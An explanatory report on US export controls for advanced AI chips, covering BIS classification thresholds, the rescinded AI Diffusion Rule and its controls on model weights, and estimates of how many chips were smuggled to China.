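# Export controls on advanced AI chips and government-to-government chip agreements

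## How do export controls on AI chips work?

Export controls are laws that limit what people and companies may send out of a country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has required licenses for many foreign sales of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. China is the main target. The US government has also begun to use access to the chips as a bargaining tool. According to a legal advisory published by Mondaq (2026), it made deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 that allowed large exports under strict security and reporting requirements.

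The current controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In it, BIS argued that the Chinese government was modernizing its armed forces partly through "military-civil fusion", a policy of putting civilian research and industry to military use, and that advanced computing would help with this modernization. A later BIS statement, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*, lists the uses BIS has in mind: faster military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, and the surveillance of citizens.

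### Why the number of chips matters

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters. A company trains the model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, does thousands of these calculations in parallel, many more than an ordinary computer processor can.

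A single advanced chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model. US regulators have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to mark out the largest models. The H100, a data-center chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it sustains 40 percent of that, a fair assumption for a large training run, one H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. With 750 chips, the run would take more than ten years, and with 100,000 linked to work as one machine, it would take about a month. A few chips that evade the controls are therefore of little use to a company that wants to train a leading model, but tens of thousands would be useful.

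Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes many chips, because every answer to every user requires computation for as long as the service lasts. But the bottleneck is often memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, because the chip must read a large share of the model's parameters from memory to produce each word. This helps explain which chips Nvidia later designed for China.

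### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, and a finished chip can travel from Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rules in section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that there are several of these rules, each for a particular combination of items, destinations, users or uses.

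1. A company produces the item outside the United States. (Items in the United States, and most items of US origin wherever they are, fall under the EAR anyway.)
2. The item is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. Advanced chips almost always meet this condition, because their designers use American design software and the factories use American machines.
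3. The item is of a type that the particular rule covers, such as an AI chip above a set performance.
4. The item is going to a destination that the rule covers, or the seller knows that a covered party is involved. For advanced computing items the destination can now be anywhere in the world, a scope that BIS kept in its rule of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

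An item that passes all four steps is "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the seller must separately work out which license requirements apply, and many transactions need no license. For example, an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese company in Tokyo is subject to the EAR but can normally go without a license.

The chip also remains subject to the EAR if a foreign company, such as one in Taiwan or Malaysia, builds it into a server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Without that provision, a seller could avoid the controls by having the chip built into a product abroad.

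The controls depend on how much the world's chip factories rely on American inputs. Companies that commented on the 2022 controls warned that foreign firms would "design out" American products to escape the EAR. BIS replied in its October 2023 rule on chipmaking tools that it had narrowed the controls partly to avoid giving foreign firms that incentive. Chipmakers have so far found it hard to replace American inputs for leading-edge chips.

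### The parts of a control

A server maker in Taiwan with an order for a thousand H100s has to check the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose to find out whether it needs a license.

The first step in applying the controls is to classify the item on the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives every controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover other products that contain these chips, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by, for example, classifying an AI server as encryption equipment.

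Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, including D:1 for countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 for those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 for those under a US arms embargo. A country can belong to more than one group. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. China here includes Hong Kong. BIS lists Macau separately but treats it the same way. The license requirement for AI chips covers all three groups, except for some countries that also appear in groups of closer partners (A:5 and A:6). Since November 2026, it has also covered several countries outside the three groups.

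Whether a seller needs a license also depends on the buyer. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign parties to whom sellers may not ship controlled items without a license, which it usually refuses. For AI chips, a broader provision also requires a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. The server maker can therefore ship the thousand H100s to a German company in Frankfurt without a license, but needs one to ship them to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. Exporters later asked whether it had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS never enforced. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had not.

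Finally, an end-use control requires a license because of what the buyer will do with the item. The 2022 rule had one for supercomputers in China, and the rule of November 2026 added one for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries. These controls depend on the seller's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

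The EAR also apply these rules to a "reexport", which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of user or use within one country. If the German company later sells its H100s to the Chinese subsidiary across town, that sale needs its own license.

When a sale requires a license, the seller may qualify for an exception instead. Otherwise it applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the review standard BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve, while under a presumption of approval it approves by default. In case-by-case review, BIS weighs the particulars without a default. For five countries that BIS added in November 2026, for instance, the National Law Review lists the factors as the effect on US security and foreign policy,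 the quality of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement.

The standard for reviewing license applications can matter as much as the license requirement itself. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to Macau and D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. Most other buyers in the countries covered by the rule also needed a license, but with a presumption of approval. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement for China but moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which greatly improved the chances of getting a license.

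A company that ships without a required license is liable even if it did not know it was breaking the law. Mondaq's advisory puts the civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for deliberate evasion, which can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Measuring a chip

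BIS sets performance thresholds instead of listing controlled chips by name, and a chip that reaches them falls under 3A090. The thresholds use two measures, which BIS defines in the text of 3A090 republished in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the chip can do:

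TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, where each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers count the multiplication and addition as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet usually includes the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest one counts.

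Performance density relates this power to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area includes every logic die made with modern "non-planar" transistors, the three-dimensional kind in all recent advanced chips. The thresholds are these:

| Entry | A chip falls under it if it has |
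|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; **or** TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92; **or** TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92 |

Neither entry covers a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not designed or marketed for data centers, which excludes most gaming hardware.

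The density measure is meant to stop manufacturers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, for customers to wire together. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimeters, close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece, has a density of 5.92. A smaller chip of the same quality has the same density, so it falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 1,600.

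Nvidia's H100 and H20 show how the thresholds apply. The data sheet for the server version of the H100 lists a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros. BIS counts only dense calculation, which runs at half that speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, using the same large die as the H100 with much of its computing capacity disabled.

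| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
| Entry | 3A090.a | none |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. (The Vanguard USA's report supports this calculation by equating 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.) The H20 narrowly avoids 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points, or just over 1 percent, below 2,400, and its density is a little under 3.2. The chip was almost certainly designed to stay below these limits. Its oversized die helped, because on a die half as large the same TPP would have given a density of 5.8, and the H20 would have needed a license for China under 3A090.b.

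By this measure, the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power. But neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory, and the H20's memory is faster, at roughly 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. The H20 is therefore much weaker for training but good for running models, where memory is often the bottleneck. The US government evidently agreed, since in April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China required a license, even though the chip fell under neither entry.

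Exporters calculate for themselves whether a chip's performance makes it subject to controls. But a factory that makes chips to someone else's design may not know what the finished product can do, or its customer may lie about it. So since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip leaving such a factory is a 3A090.a data-center chip. The factory can rebut this presumption with performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized or, in some circumstances, with an attestation that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

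### Three rounds of rules, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule created entries 3A090 and 4A090 and required licenses to send the items they cover to China. It added two foreign direct product rules that applied the same requirement to chips made in Taiwanese and other foreign factories, and it restricted exports of the machines China could use to make its own advanced chips. BIS extended the controls to Macau in January 2023, citing the risk that goods would be sent on to the mainland. A larger gap was that the rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two leading chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, with their speed at AI arithmetic largely intact.

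In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed in the definition with TPP and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. To close off indirect routes, it extended the license requirement from China and Macau to the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which then included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and used the headquarters provision to cover Chinese companies that bought through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese firms could also design their own AI chips and have foreign factories make them. BIS therefore put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List, and foreign factories have since needed a license to supply them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could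 understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

The rule of December 2024 was largely meant to keep China from making the advanced chips it could no longer buy. It restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and new foreign direct product rules extended the controls to equipment from other countries if its makers had used American technology or if it contained chips that could not be produced without such technology. A companion rule added more Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers to the Entity List. The December rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip and feed it data. A new entry, 3A090.c, requires a license to ship such memory to Macau or D:5 countries if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area. The entry does not cover memory already packaged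 with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so the H20, which includes fast memory, stayed off the control list.

At the end of 2024, a company in Brazil or Malaysia could still buy any number of H100s without a license if it had no parent company in a D:5 country and BIS had no other objection to the buyer or the use. A Chinese company could rent time on those chips. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer, although WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the status of such access through third countries as not fully settled.

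## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and what was left open when it was dropped?

BIS tried to close both gaps in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send chips in entry 3A090.a, or computers containing them, to any country. It also placed the first US export control on AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and for those 18 months companies had to work out for themselves which parts still mattered.

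### Three groups of countries

The favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with its headquarters and data center in this group could buy any number of chips under a license exception. It had to certify that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to a company from outside the group or rent such a company enough computing to train a model the rule controlled. A company headquartered in India could not use the exception for a data center in Germany.

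For Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS kept the existing presumption of denial.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states. Here BIS set limits on quantity. It stated them in TPP, and dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives the number of chips:

| What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases without a license, per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
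| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,899 |
| The same, if the country's government gave assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,798 |
| One company with national validated status in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 39,982 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,858 |

The commonly used round figures (1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 H100s) are therefore accurate. Newer chips would have reached the limits in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country would have reached its basic cap with about 22,000 of them.

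The license-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s was for research and small businesses. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The buyer had to purchase directly from an exporter, not through a distributor, and BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries shared one allowance. A buyer could still have used several shell companies to hide common ownership and collect an allowance for each. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, raised this problem and proposed an allowance of about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years as chips improved.

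Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap, and after that it would refuse. The cap covered 2025 through 2027 as a whole. In a single data center, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so the cap would not have kept a country from training a large model. BIS accepted this because it expected the leading developers to move on to much larger clusters, and it wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop any model short of the most advanced.

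A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 percent if it committed to protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS left the form of such an agreement open. A company that wanted to exceed a country's cap could name officials there for the US government to contact. No government had obtained a higher cap when the rule came out, and the list of countries with higher caps in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) is empty.

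### Validated data centers

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS vets once and then allows to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule split the status into two kinds, national and universal.

Companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Each company's limit rose every quarter through 2026. BIS set the limits to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would require. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips bought under this status did not count toward the country's cap. Several validated companies could operate in the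 same country. The country cap of 50,000 H100s therefore applied mainly to buyers that had not accepted BIS's security conditions, and a country could host many times that number in validated data centers.

Universal status was for companies from the favored group, such as the large American cloud providers. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but they could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, such as India.

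Both kinds of status came with many security conditions. Each data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country. The company had until January 2026 to meet most of these requirements.

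Other conditions were meant to prevent diversion. Twice a year, the company had to tell BIS how many controlled chips it had and where they were. It had to keep records for five years, allow inspections, and report within 30 days any theft or loss in transit. It also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in D:5 countries. Applicants for national status had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

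BIS also restricted how the chips could be used. A company with 320,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about three months, but a validated company needed permission to train a model covered by the rule's weight control in a middle-group country. Without permission, it could still run finished models there and train less advanced ones.

The rule was inconsistent about whether national status required an agreement between governments. The security guidelines made a company from the middle group eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and the company could lose its status if either side ended the arrangement. Another provision said only that Washington "may" seek assurances before granting the status. On the stricter reading, a middle-group company could build a very large cluster only after its government made a deal with Washington. But an American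 cloud provider with universal status could build one in the same country without such a deal, within its percentage limits.

### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who has them and some ordinary code can run the model, and can remove its safeguards more easily than a customer who uses it through the developer's website. Weights are files, so a thief can copy them and send them anywhere. BIS therefore created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, and required a license to send them to any country. It set a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the favored group.

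Companies from the favored group could store weights abroad without a license, except in Macau and the D:5 countries, if the facility met the main security conditions. One condition applied to any connection fast enough to carry the whole model off the computers that held it within six months. The company had to restrict such a connection to a narrow interface for purposes such as answering users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is only about 64 kilobytes per second.

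The control did not cover models with published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of such models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal them. The control's scope would therefore have depended on how far closed models stayed ahead of published ones.

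The weight control also affected rented computing. BIS claimed authority over weights trained abroad on controlled chips. It warned cloud providers that if they trained a controlled model for a customer from outside the favored group, the customer might export the weights illegally and the provider could share the blame. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, this in effect restricted Chinese AI developers' ability to rent computing. It applied only to the largest models, so a Chinese company could still have rented chips for smaller ones.

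### The reasons for the rule and the objections

BIS thought even a small number of advanced chips could help the Chinese armed forces. In other countries, it was more concerned about large clusters, because only these could train the most advanced models. Such models might help people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in places where theft and diversion were unlikely. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before the technology spread.

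A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where the chips were going, including those that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS believed that American companies might need foreign data centers to keep their lead, and that other countries should benefit from AI. It therefore left smaller sales largely alone and placed no new limits on using American models over the internet. Carnegie described the result as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other governments.

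As soon as BIS released the rule, Nvidia argued that it would do nothing for US security and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming computers was largely mistaken, because a BIS exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers covered every country except Macau and those in the D:5 group. The security complaint is harder to assess, because most buyers in the middle group had no connection to China, but BIS could not easily identify those that did without seeing the transactions.

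Several other technology companies also argued that the rule would hold back American business without making the country safer, though some AI companies supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The software company Oracle wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with American products before Chinese competitors could win the market. Carnegie replied that most data centers contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the cap left most countries plenty of room for commercial use. But it agreed with the industry about India, which would soon have reached its cap, and about the 7 percent limit on cloud providers, which added little security beyond the 25 percent limit and the other conditions.

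The favored group left out India and Israel, which both complained, as well as Switzerland, Iceland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland and Portugal. Moving a large cluster from Berlin to Warsaw would have been a reexport to a capped country. BIS had chosen the favored countries by whether their governments worked to prevent diversion and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests, but it did not explain how each of the other countries fell short. A government could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule described no way to join the favored group. Carnegie considered this a serious flaw and recommended adding the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland, and telling other governments that they could earn a place.

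The Trump administration took up several of these objections. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claimed that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Kharon, BIS also accused the previous administration of downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS elsewhere called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The rule was complex, but Carnegie argued that the problem was too, and that any simpler policy would have to give up one of the three aims.

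### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS promised a simpler replacement but was slow to produce one. It sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The old text formally remained in force. On August 7, 2026, the government's online edition of the regulations still included the exception for the 18 allies (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Brazil without a license would have broken the regulations as written, but BIS had told its staff to ignore such violations.

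Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether BIS could do this by press release. The Commerce Department replied that it had only started repealing the rule and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted that the repeal was not yet final, but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. That made the decision a rule too, and the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The finding came a year after the announcement and did not restart enforcement. According to Pillsbury, the finding left companies to decide how much risk to take.

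The older controls still applied, so exporters needed a license for any sale that the headquarters provision covered and, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. Buyers in the rest of the middle group, including India, Malaysia and most of Latin America, could again import any number of chips, for clusters of any size, without a license. American cloud providers no longer had to prepare to keep half their computing power in the United States, and BIS never received the twice-yearly counts it could have used to locate the largest clusters.

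The security standards for data centers lapsed for a related reason. Companies would have accepted guards, audits and inspections to get more chips than the caps allowed. Without caps, a data center in Malaysia had nothing to gain from validated status. In countries where BIS required licenses, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it could still attach conditions to them. Elsewhere it could only advise, and in May 2025 it published guidance on how companies could detect and prevent diversion.

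Because the control on model weights was not enforced, American developers could store their most advanced models in most countries without meeting any export security standard. The limit on training large models for Chinese customers also ended, which reopened the gap in controls on rented computing. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a narrower warning that BIS left in place. Sellers had to treat it as a red flag if a data center trained models for companies from D:5 countries, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models that could support such uses.

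The most consequential uncertainty came from older requirements that BIS had rewritten or moved when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes in its account of the November 2026 rule that companies did not know whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid. The license requirement for Chinese companies abroad was also unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about 3A090.a chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement, but left the part about the weaker 3A090.b chips in place. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters thought that the 3A090.a part had lapsed too. On that reading, a Chinese company's Frankfurt subsidiary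 would have needed a license for a weaker chip but not for an H100.

BIS almost certainly did not intend this, but it did not issue clarifying guidance until May 31, 2026, a year later. BIS (2026) explained that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq pointed out that some companies might have broken the law by then without realizing it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad in the meantime. BIS did not order data centers to stop using chips they already had.

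Some of the provisions whose status was in doubt were useful to industry. One exception in the AI Diffusion Rule let private manufacturers outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products without the chips counting toward a country's cap. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this exception, along with the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, when it formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule's other provisions in November 2026.

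### The alternatives that Carnegie considered

Carnegie published its analysis on May 8, 2025, five days before BIS's announcement. It favored keeping a system of country groups, with the corrections described above, and compared this with three alternatives.

The first was to try to keep advanced AI computing in the United States by restricting exports even to allies. Carnegie expected this to slow American companies, because they would need electricity from countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia to build data centers quickly enough. Japan and the Netherlands might also retaliate by relaxing their controls on the machines China needs to make chips.

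Repealing the rule without replacing it would please industry and save BIS a lot of work. But Carnegie warned that smuggling through third countries would continue, and that if Washington also dropped the older controls on the Gulf and Central Asia, it would lose its leverage there. Strategically important data centers would move to countries that offered generous subsidies and cheap labor but did not share US interests.

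The remaining option was to require licenses everywhere and relax them country by country in exchange for concessions, such as lower tariffs or less investment in China. Carnegie predicted that this would leave the government "bogged down in dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions". Four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) can review each application, and disagreements can reach the president. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Carnegie thought that officials under such pressure would either accept too little in return for the chips or unintentionally halt exports.

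The Trump administration combined two of these approaches. It left most of the middle group without license requirements and bargained with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the 2023 controls still gave it something to offer. Because it did not demand a separate deal from every country, the backlog Carnegie had predicted did not form. Carnegie's forecast about smuggling was more accurate. It had warned that controls on one set of countries would push the trade elsewhere in Asia or into Latin America and lead to more controls. In November 2026, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it imposed license requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

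## How do restricted buyers get the chips anyway?

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy advanced AI chips can still get access to them in two ways. They can buy chips smuggled into China without the license that US law requires, or they can rent chips in data centers in Malaysia, Japan or another country and use them over the internet. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for some of the data centers involved.

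Smuggling and cloud rental overlap in practice. A cloud provider that rents chips to Chinese customers has a real reason to order thousands of them, so if it later sends some to China, the original sale may have looked normal. Detecting this requires someone to count the chips in person.

### Estimates of the smuggled total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has twice estimated the scale of chip smuggling. Before there was much evidence of smuggling, CNAS (2023) forecast that Chinese buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

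For the later estimate, CNAS modeled shell companies that buy small batches of chips from resellers, and front companies that operate as cloud providers, buy larger batches and send some of the chips on. It gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. It then drew random values from these ranges many times and recorded the spread of the totals. The ranges come largely from news reports in which smugglers and sellers described their own business, and some of these people may have exaggerated.

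CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips.

US officials estimated in mid-2025 that far fewer restricted Nvidia chips, about 25,000, had reached China, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the investigations and the black market told Bloomberg they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000.

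The most detailed estimate of smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

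Epoch calculated the total in two ways:

- It listed cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median result was 530,000.
- It multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median result was 700,000.

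The adjustment for undetected smuggling is the weakest step in the estimate. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, most likely around 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total at one end of that range is eight times the total at the other. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power across all the listed cases, and no court has ruled on either.

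Epoch's final range is probably too narrow as well. The low ends of its two calculations are 180,000 and 230,000, but the low end of the combined estimate is 290,000, because Epoch averaged random draws from both. This treats the errors in the two calculations as independent, even though both rely on some of the same cases and news reports.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch drew on the CNAS model to calculate sales within China. The three estimates therefore share much of their evidence, and ChinaTalk's adds less confirmation than an independent estimate would. Together they make a total in the hundreds of thousands more likely than one in the tens of thousands, but they don't narrow it down much further.

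Even 290,000 H100s would be more than enough to train a leading model if they were all in one place, but much of the trade seems to be in smaller batches. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

### What prosecutors have charged

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting $510 million worth of servers to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Epoch's reading of the indictment suggests a larger scheme. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that could not have used so many, and that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants went to China. The $510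 million covers only the servers that prosecutors specifically say arrived there, in April and May 2025.

Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average cost per chip, $510 million would have bought about 16,000, almost two-thirds of the 25,000 that US officials had estimated for the entire trade. If prosecutors prove this part of their case, the official estimate was almost certainly too low.

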